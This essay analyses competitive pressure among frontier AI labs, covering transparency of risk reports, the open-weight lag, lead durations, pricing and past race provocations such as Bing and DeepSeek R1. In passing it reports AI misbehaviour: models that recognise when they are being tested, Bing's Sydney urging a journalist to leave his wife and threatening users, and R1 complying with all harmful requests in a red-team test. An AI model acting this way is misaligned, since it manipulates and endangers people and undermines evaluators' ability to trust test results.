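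Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The numbers hardly differ, but readers of the public version could not tell how close to two the estimate was, and METR judged that this version understated the acceleration.

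Safety test results are also hard for outsiders to check. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a good score may not predict how a model behaves in use. An outsider would need to see how the lab ran the test and what the model did. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* found that Anthropic's argument in an earlier risk report, from February 2026, relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including the company's internal tests. METR could ask the company more than two dozen questions, but ordinary readers had to take the answers on trust.

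Even METR sees only what the labs choose to show it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models, including the full reasoning that they hide from customers. In return, METR let any company leave the exercise without public notice and remove its own confidential information. METR also admits that it avoided comparing the companies and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central to its findings. It needs the labs' goodwill to get access again. Hidden capabilities therefore also hinder mutual restraint, since no lab can easily verify that the others have slowed down.

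Outsiders know least about how much compute goes to safety work. Tom's Hardware's estimate of Anthropic's research compute does not separate safety research from capability research. Publishing the percentage would help only if the labs agreed on what counts as safety work. Safety and capability work overlap, so a lab that wanted to look responsible could include every training run that teaches a model to follow instructions.

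### How far open-weight models lag behind

The lag between closed and open-weight models shows how long closure keeps a capability out of general circulation. Epoch AI measures this lag by comparing each leading open-weight model with the closed models that reached the same score earlier on its Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. Across the leading open-weight models from January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight points.

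The lag depends on what Epoch AI measures:

| Published | What the models did | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity tasks | 6–7 months |

The figures, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggest that the general gap widened slightly in early 2026, but a change of one month is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

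The true gap between open and closed models may be larger than public benchmarks suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It found that the public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from faults at the outside companies that testers pay to run open-weight models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, also criticizes standard tests for giving every model the same simple tools, when customers use models with the more elaborate software that developers trained them to work with.

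A model that is several months behind the frontier can still be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that almost nobody did valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 in 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that Anthropic built its business on.

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Alibaba releases the weights of some Qwen models and keeps others, such as Qwen3-Max, closed. Google and OpenAI have released smaller open-weight models but keep their best ones closed. In 2024 Albergotti called Meta the lone outlier among the big American companies for sharing its leading models, but in April 2026 Meta offered its new flagship, Muse Spark, only through an API.

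### What closure costs, and what release risks

Outsiders can study an open-weight model without asking the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba without either company's involvement, but it did all the listed evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the developers. A partnership can give testers information that the weights don't contain, such as how staff use the model, but the developer can end it.

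Closure slows research in other ways. Each lab has to pay for experiments that a competitor may already have tried, and academics cannot build on results they never see. Albergotti gives the example of IBM, which conceived a simpler kind of computer processor in 1975 but had no commercial use for it. Researchers at Berkeley heard of the idea five years later and developed it with government money, and processors of this type now run practically every smartphone. If IBM had kept the idea secret, the technology would probably have taken longer to arrive.

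More openness would mainly help other well-funded labs. Daniel Zhang of Stanford told Albergotti that researchers there often lacked enough compute even for a doctoral thesis, so few could have repeated a frontier training run from a published recipe. If rivals could use a lab's discoveries, the lab might have less reason to pay for them. In one model of AI development, full publication removes the incentive to race altogether.

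The risks of releasing weights are easiest to see in cybersecurity. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in Firefox, the fix becomes public before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Each attack needed one click from the victim. A closed lab could watch for customers doing this and close their accounts. Z.ai, which released GLM 5.3's weights, cannot do this when people run the model on their own machines, and it cannot recall the copies. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws first, but they also have to get the fix to every user.

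The case for closure is therefore strongest for the weights of models with dangerous abilities. It is weaker for training methods, which help both honest researchers and careless competitors. It is weakest for safety test results and the share of compute spent on safety, because a lab could publish most of this information without helping an attacker. Keeping weights private also only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. If open-weight models stay six or seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, software companies have about half a year to prepare after a closed model first becomes capable of a new kind of attack, before anyone can run a model that can do the same.

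## Do the leading labs lack competitive pressure?

Goldstein and Salib distinguish between inferring market power from an industry's structure, such as its fixed costs, and looking directly at what firms charge and how easily customers can leave. The structure of frontier AI favours a few large firms, but that doesn't settle whether competition still forces those firms to keep improving.

If the labs lacked competitive pressure, a leading model would stay ahead for years, and customers would stay with a lab that had fallen behind. A lab under pressure would lose its lead quickly, cut its prices, lose business to rivals and newcomers, and hurry its releases.

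### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI has calculated how long each model stayed at the top of its capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for almost a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. The median lead among the 17 was about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. The longest leads since March 2023 were:

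| Model | Developer | Days at the top | Next leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 352 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) |
| o1 | OpenAI | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 96 | o1 (OpenAI) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 84 | o1-mini (OpenAI) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 61 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 58 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |

The count of 17 overstates how often the lead passed between companies. In three of these six cases OpenAI replaced its own model, so it led continuously for 194 days from September 2024, although neither o1-mini nor o1 led for as long as 100 days. OpenAI also led on Epoch AI's scores from 11 December 2025 until June 2026, with four successive models.

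But OpenAI had close rivals throughout that second run. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day in February as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points lower. In June Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro, and by November Anthropic held the record. These gaps are far smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's score, which spans about ten points. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, and says some leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Even so, a lab that stopped improving its models in 2026 would probably have lost the lead within months.

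Epoch AI's index doesn't include price. The OECD accounts for price by finding the cheapest model on sale at each level of quality (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*). It calls these models the AI Economic Frontier, and a model drops off when another offers the same quality for less. Over three years the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, and they typically stayed there for only a few months. Not all eight are frontier labs, because some qualify with cheap models of modest ability.

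Customers' choices change about as fast. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. The ten most popular models there in December 2025 handled about 60% of the tokens, and none of them had been on sale in February.

### Why falling prices prove little

The price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models in general fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers content with 2023 quality can therefore save a great deal, but most OpenRouter customers moved to better models instead, and the average price they paid per token stayed about the same.

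Lower prices don't prove that there is competition, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. Suppose demand falls by ε% whenever the price rises by 1%, where ε is greater than one. A monopolist then makes the most profit by charging its unit cost multiplied by ε/(ε − 1). If ε is 2, it charges twice its cost. When better chips and software reduce the cost of a million tokens from $10 to $1, the monopolist cuts its price by 90%, from $20 to $2. Profit margins are a better test of competition, since strong price competition would push the price down towards $1.

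Sellers of open-weight models compete strongly on price. Any company with enough chips can sell access to one of these models, and in late 2025 at least ten companies offered each of the 14 most widely available models. Weighted by use, the prices of open-weight models changed in about one week in ten, compared with one week in a hundred for closed models. Most closed models kept their launch price the whole time they were on sale, and Anthropic charged almost the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

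Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores. Yet open-weight models handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more use. It concludes that closed developers keep their pricing power for important work. The comparison is rough, because expensive models also tend to be better. When Demirer and colleagues compared sellers of the same model, customers responded more strongly to price, with demand rising slightly more than 1% for each 1% cut.

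Price competition also seems weak at the frontier, since Anthropic's margin on serving customers has risen steeply. The leading labs seem to compete mostly by offering a better model at a similar price. Customers' bills may even rise, because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task than chatbots.

### Customers add suppliers more often than they leave

*The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. These figures match those published by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, so they need independent support.

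Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) provides some evidence of competitive pressure. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, analysed payments by more than 70,000 businesses. In its data, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July 2026 and passed OpenAI's for the first time. Ramp's customers may not be typical, but revenue also shifted towards Anthropic. In the first half of 2025 OpenAI took in about $4.3bn, according to The Information, nearly four times as much as Anthropic. Mint's forecasts for 2026 put Anthropic ahead.

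Few customers left a supplier while this was happening. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that 11% of business teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same one. Ramp found that 52% of businesses using OpenAI or Anthropic used both. Much of the change in market share therefore came from new spending. Demirer and colleagues found that each new Claude Sonnet took most of its OpenRouter business from older Sonnets and little from other companies' models.

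A company with two suppliers can leave one more easily, but many companies are less flexible than this suggests. Demirer and colleagues analyzed data from Microsoft's Azure cloud through mid-2025 and found that more than half of firms used a single model in any given month. Most of the others gave one model over 90% of their work.

OpenAI's sales kept growing while its market share fell, so falling behind reduced its growth more than its existing income. The same loss of share would hurt more in a stagnant market. But a lab that has signed contracts for years of future compute, as Anthropic has, relies on growth to pay for them.

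### How far newcomers have got

The French company Mistral, China's DeepSeek and Musk's xAI were all founded in 2023, and two years later each was winning business on OpenRouter. DeepSeek's share reached 20% in mid-2025. André and colleagues point out that its R1 model, released that January, had shown that an almost unknown company could come close to the best models at a tenth of the price. xAI briefly took the largest share after it released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap programming model that was free at first through several coding tools. Mistral's share stayed between 1% and 10%.

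OpenRouter's customers are mostly start-ups and app developers, who can easily switch models. Demirer and colleagues warn against treating market shares on OpenRouter as those of the whole market. Larger and more cautious businesses are harder for a newcomer to win as customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that very few American businesses used Chinese models, and that those that did were mostly heavy users of AI.

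The newcomers have also had trouble taking the lead in capability. In July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 equalled the score of OpenAI's o3, which was less than three months old, but OpenAI had already released the stronger o3-pro. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. On OpenRouter, the number of companies offering closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number offering open-weight models grew to 75.

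A new company can therefore enter the market fairly easily if it gives away its model weights and accepts a place behind the leaders, but it needs billions of dollars to get as close to the front as xAI did. Companies that stay behind still put pressure on the leaders as fast followers.

### Hurried releases and what staff say

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index on 18 November 2025. Two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told staff to put off other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and regained the lead after 23 days. The Verge had reported that competition led OpenAI to bring the release forward from later that month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the company had been working on the model for many months.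 Both accounts may be true, since a lab can bring forward the release of a frontier model even though it cannot develop one in three weeks.

Employees describe similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who know why their companies hurry. But managers who want to go fast anyway can blame their rivals, so the statement would be weak evidence by itself. It is more convincing alongside the short leads and OpenAI's response to Gemini 3.

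### Where competition is weak

Three or four labs can compete fiercely with one another and still face little threat from most newcomers, which lack the money and chips. Anthropic and OpenAI also share investors, including Amazon and Nvidia. An investor with shares in two rivals gains little when one cuts prices to take the other's customers.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that shared shareholders raised fares on US airline routes by 3–7%, though other economists dispute this. The finding may not apply to AI, because Amazon and Nvidia also supply the labs and benefit when lower prices lead customers to use more AI.

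Labs can also choose who gets their best models. The OECD warns that a lab could reserve them for selected customers, which would favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Businesses without access would have to use weaker models, no matter how many labs were competing at the frontier.

Competition is weaker still over what customers cannot see. A programmer can compare two models on her own code in an afternoon, but she cannot compare how carefully the labs tested models that only their own staff use. The large labs also don't appear to win much business by being open, judging by their middling transparency scores. A lab can therefore be under great pressure to improve its product but very little pressure to publish its test results.

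### When Google could afford to wait

The leading labs faced less competitive pressure before 2023. In January 2020 Google researchers described Meena, a chatbot that had beaten other chatbots in their conversation tests. Google did not release even a demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. Two of Meena's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use its successor, LaMDA. Google's managers repeatedly refused because it did not meet company standards for safety and fairness, according to the Wall Street Journal. The two men left in 2021 and founded Character.ai. Google let small groups of the public try a restricted version of LaMDA in August 2022.

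The managers' concerns were reasonable, since chatbots then often made things up. But Google also had little to gain from a release. A chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for search ads, and no rival's chatbot was yet drawing people away from search.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That December, Google's leaders told staff that the company had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more "reputational risk", CNBC reported. But in March 2023 Google opened Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public. The technology had changed little in those four months, so competition from ChatGPT is the most likely reason Google changed its mind.

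This is good evidence that a lack of pressure can delay a product, but weaker evidence that it slows research. While Google was holding LaMDA back, it trained PaLM, a language model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3, and published a paper about it in April 2022.

The claim that the leading labs lack competitive pressure still had some merit through 2023, when no rival could match GPT-4, but it is wrong about frontier capability in 2026. The few labs at the front have considerable power over prices, and high costs protect them from most newcomers, but none of them can stop improving its models for long without falling behind the others. The pressure to improve capability is already strong, so anyone who wants to start a race now would need to show that adding more would speed up progress.

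## What happened when someone set out to start an AI race?

People have deliberately tried to add competitive pressure at least three times. In 2015 a group of technologists founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. In 2023 Microsoft relaunched its search engine to provoke Google into a contest. In 2025 the American government declared a race with China. The rivals' responses are mostly on record, but nobody can observe what the rivals would have done without the provocation.

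### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk. He wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

Google had bought DeepMind, the leading AI lab of the time, a year earlier. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in April 2026, he testified that OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). OpenAI's lawyers said he had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes".

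The two sides agreed about the original motive, however. Central Florida Public Media's *Sam Altman's testimony begins in Musk trial* (2026) reports that both legal teams described the founders as rushing to counterbalance Google so that no single company would control artificial general intelligence (AGI). The jury found Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Jurors therefore never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

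The contest's first clear effect was to raise researchers' pay. DeepMind seems to have responded before OpenAI was announced. On 11 December 2015, hours before the announcement, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding staff's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI had to hire the best people in the world "or we will get whipped by Deepmind".

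Computing power soon mattered more. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, estimated that one of Google's AI teams had about 100,000 GPUs. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. As a non-profit it raised less than $45m from Musk and a little over $90m from other donors, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). Musk left the board in February 2018. In a message that December, published by the archive Tech Emails, he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of mattering without far more money and wrote that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

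OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1bn that July. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that the change had been critical to competing with DeepMind for chips and scientists, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial* (2026). So the cost of competing with a profit-seeking company led OpenAI to seek profits too, although its founders had wanted to keep AGI away from that company.

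OpenAI's founders did think about safety. In June 2015 Altman called it "a first-class requirement". In its 2018 charter OpenAI warned of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help. But it left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise is also weak because if several labs are close and each thinks itself the most careful, none of them has to stop.

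There is little sign that OpenAI made Google release anything sooner in the seven years before ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, the company would probably have kept LaMDA from the public for longer, but Google's research might have gone just as fast.

OpenAI also led to more competitors when former employees founded Anthropic and Musk later founded xAI. The founders wanted no single company to control AI, and none does, but they achieved this by helping to create the race that OpenAI warned about in its charter. No one can know whether Google alone would have been safer. It would have had more time but no rival to expose its mistakes.

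### Microsoft's attempt to make Google "dance"

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine that answered questions with an OpenAI model. "The race starts today," said Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. He told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond, and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance." He also had a financial motive, as Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2bn in revenue.

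| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches the new Bing for a limited group of users |
| 8 February | Alphabet, Google's parent, loses about $100bn in market value after reporters find an error in an advertisement for Bard |
| 17 February | Microsoft limits Bing to five questions per conversation |
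| 21 March | Google opens Bard to the public in America and Britain |
| 20 April | Google announces the merger of its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind |
| 6 December | Google announces Gemini, the merged lab's answer to GPT-4 |

Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, so the dates don't support the technology writer Tercek's suggestion, in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*, that Nadella's taunts baited Google into showing Bard too early. Google was more likely responding to ChatGPT and to press reports of Microsoft's plans. It was certainly in a hurry. In Google's advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which astronomers in Chile had taken in 2004. Bing had also made up some figures in Microsoft's demonstration, but nobody publicised them for about a week.

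Tercek gives a good reason why Microsoft would risk more than Google. Google's home page had 8.5 billion visits a day, so a bad product could badly damage its business. Few people relied on Bing, so Microsoft could experiment with it. A company that is far behind has less to lose from a careless release, and its rival then has to choose between taking the same risk and looking slow.

Bing behaved strangely within days. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. It threatened and insulted other users. Microsoft found that long conversations confused the model and limited them to five questions, which stopped most of this behavior. Microsoft began to relax the limit a few days later.

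Microsoft could have found the problem earlier, because a user had complained about a rude chatbot called Sydney on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Musk's case that OpenAI had launched test versions of ChatGPT in India through Microsoft without first getting approval from its safety reviewers or its board, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. The public version of Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI was still preparing for its own release.

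Managers at both companies put speed first. The New York Times reported that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things they could fix later. He believed whoever started first would win in the long run. Bloomberg reported that Google's head of AI governance overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions in their report and added some risks to it.

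The harm from all this seems to have been small because Bing could do little except talk. Thousands of users found in a week what Microsoft's testers had missed or ignored, so one could take Bing as a case for releasing a product and fixing it in public. But the same approach would be much riskier with a model that can write working cyberattacks.

The contest clearly sped up product releases, but its effect on research is less certain. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before the contest began. The best evidence that the contest affected research is Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind, which had worked separately for nine years. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining them would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Four days earlier, the New York Times had reported panic at Google because Samsung might make Bing the default search engine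 on its phones.

But ChatGPT would probably have forced Google to act even if Nadella had said nothing. Microsoft gained little. Bing's share of global search rose by less than one percentage point in 2023, according to StatCounter, and Google later built models that overtook OpenAI's.

### The American government's race with China

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. It said that America was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It promised to cut regulation and speed up permits for data centres. It also proposed some safety work, including research on understanding and controlling models, and government tests of frontier models for threats to national security.

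Race language had already affected policy by then. When President Trump took office in January 2025, he rescinded President Biden's order requiring developers to report safety test results. Arbel and Tokson describe how technology lobbyists then used China as an argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. But the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a budget bill three weeks before the plan came out.

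American officials have since used the same argument against slowing down. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice-President J.D. Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, went further when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Trump replied that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

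China responded publicly by talking about cooperation. On 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for AI at a conference in Shanghai. A month later the Chinese government announced "AI Plus", a policy to spread AI through industry and public services, with a target of more than 70% adoption in key areas by 2027. That target measures how widely AI is used, so a country could meet it without having the world's best model.

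Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that Americans, many of them in the technology industry, have constructed almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. The industry benefits if politicians believe this story, because it is an argument against regulation.

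This evidence has limits, because a government racing in secret might also propose cooperation in public, and some Chinese companies are openly ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the company's eventual goal. America has not behaved consistently either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and now lets Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China on certain conditions. A government convinced that the winner would take everything would be unlikely to sell its opponent chips that could help it win.

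The plan's effect on the pace of AI is hard to isolate because spending on data centres was already rising steeply. Its effect on safety rules is clearer than its effect on the safety of the models. Developers no longer had to report tests under Biden's order, but that does not prove they tested less.

The greater danger may be that China comes to believe what American politicians say about an AI race. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma, in which each country invests to protect itself and the other sees that investment as a threat. A race that began as a slogan could then become real, with each side citing the other's spending as proof that it was right to start.

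### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek's R1 drew a bigger immediate reaction than any of these declarations. The company released the model, a cheap open-weight rival to OpenAI's o1, on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600bn in market value in one day, because investors feared developers would need fewer chips. Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

DeepSeek had not announced a race with anyone. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company had started an earlier price war by accident. He said it had set its price slightly above what its model cost to run, and its rivals had felt obliged to follow.

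Competitors responded quickly to R1. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, giving free users access to a reasoning model for the first time. In February it began to show users more of the model's reasoning; R1 already showed its own in full. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. In China, Baidu announced that it would make its chatbot free and release the weights of its next model.

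But even here, it is uncertain what would have happened without R1. Altman had said on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. R1 therefore did not cause that release, though it may have made OpenAI more generous with it. The evidence that R1 led to lower prices and greater openness is stronger, since Baidu's chief executive had long argued for keeping models closed.

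R1's safeguards were poor. Researchers at Cisco gave it 50 harmful requests and it complied with all of them, whereas o1-preview complied with about a quarter. But Meta's largest Llama model, released six months before R1, did nearly as badly in the same test. R1's release put a capable model with weak safeguards into wide circulation, but the test does not show that competition from R1 led other labs to weaken theirs.

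Competitors visibly responded to ChatGPT and R1 within weeks or months, whereas Google did little about OpenAI for seven years after OpenAI's founders set out to compete. Companies seem to respond much more to a rival's product than to its intentions. Announcing a race may therefore do little until someone also builds a model that customers want.

### Does the race have a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI race has no finish line, partly because knowledge leaks to rivals. They say weapons have always spread to any country with the means to build them, so a military lead is temporary. In their view, a country could make its lead permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. They argue that politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so.

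Their best example of a leak is o1. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed that a model could do much better if it reasoned for longer before answering. Researchers had suspected this but didn't know whether it would work at scale. Competitors could now invest in an approach they knew worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. A leader that speeds up can therefore speed up its rivals too.

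Some technologies leak much less. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines for decades. They explain that those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that nobody can learn from a paper, while AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. Frontier AI belongs somewhere between technologies that leak easily and those that don't, because it also needs enormous investments and rare practical skills. Chinese models have kept trailing American ones by several months, so leaks have kept the lead short without removing it.

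The main reply is that recursive self-improvement could make even a short lead decisive. If a lab's models could do most of its research, the lab could run thousands of copies day and night. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which superintelligence arrives soon after AI matches people at most intellectual work.

The speed of progress matters because the same lead in time means a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. Suppose two labs follow the same path, with one six months behind the other. If capability on some scale doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If automated research makes it double every month, the leader will be 64 times as capable by the time the follower starts to speed up six months later. If the leader's progress then levels off, the follower will close most of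 the gap during the next six months.

So the disagreement is partly about how long such rapid growth could last. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, and think China would be well placed if electricity became the limit. But they overstate this point when they claim that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. China added about a third of the American total, which is still an enormous amount for one year.

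It is also partly about whether leaks would continue. Most leaks so far have come from published papers and released products. A lab that used its best model only for its own research would give rivals no answers to copy and no public proof that a new method worked. Spies and departing employees could still take the secret, but the lead might last longer than o1's did. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that automation has begun to matter. At that rate, a six-month lead represents about as much progress as a one-year lead used to, which is valuable but far from decisive.

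Even a large lead in AI might not give one country power over another. Some analysts fear that a superintelligent system could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat such attempts. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might also attack first, so even coming close to a decisive lead could be dangerous.

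Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024. He argued that America should build a "healthy lead" over China, partly so that it could use some of that lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. This is a serious argument, since a lab with no close rival has time to stop and test. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes America could build such a lead without provoking a war and would choose to use it for safety. They doubt the second assumption because the Trump administration has shown little interest in alignment.

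The argument also depends on the lead staying large. If China responded by racing harder, America would have less spare time and more reason to use it to go faster. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials in such a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind. If the winner then could not control its system, it would be harmed along with its rivals. A real finish line would make coming second much worse, but it would also give both countries more reason to take risks that could destroy the prize.

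## Would more competition speed up innovation?

ChatGPT and R1 led rivals to release products sooner. People who want a race think competition also makes the technology itself advance faster. Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether competition speeds up innovation. It reduces the profit a firm can earn without inventing anything, which gives the firm a reason to invent. But it also reduces what the firm can earn from an invention once rivals respond, which weakens that reason.

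### Why a monopolist may not bother

Suppose a monopolist earns $100m a year, and an invention would raise its profit to $150m. The monopolist would gain $50m a year, while a newcomer that made the same invention and took over the market would gain the full $150m. Economists call this difference the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profits partly replace its old ones. The argument comes from *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962).

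Arrow compared how much a cost-saving invention is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who charges many competing producers a royalty. A small improvement is worth less to the monopolist, which sells fewer units to keep its price high and so saves money on fewer units. If competing firms would sell 200m units and a monopolist 100m, an invention that saves one cent per unit is worth $2m to the inventor and only about $1m to the monopolist. For a large enough invention, the difference in value equals the monopolist's entire existing profit. Google's reluctance to release LaMDA fits this argument, since a chatbot would have replaced some of its search advertising.

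But Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent. He considered a temporary monopoly closer to competition if it came from an earlier innovation and newcomers could overturn it. The typical lead in frontier AI lasts about seven weeks, so by his definition the leading labs already compete. His argument gives good reason to fear a protected AI monopoly, but much less reason to add a sixth lab to five.

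Arrow studied cheaper ways to make an existing product, but a new AI model is also a better product. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that his result can reverse when the innovation is a new product. A monopolist that sells both the old and new products can set their prices so that neither undercuts the other, whereas a newcomer has to compete with whoever sells the old one. In one version of the paper's model, the monopolist has more reason to innovate than the newcomer exactly when the new product is higher quality than the old one.

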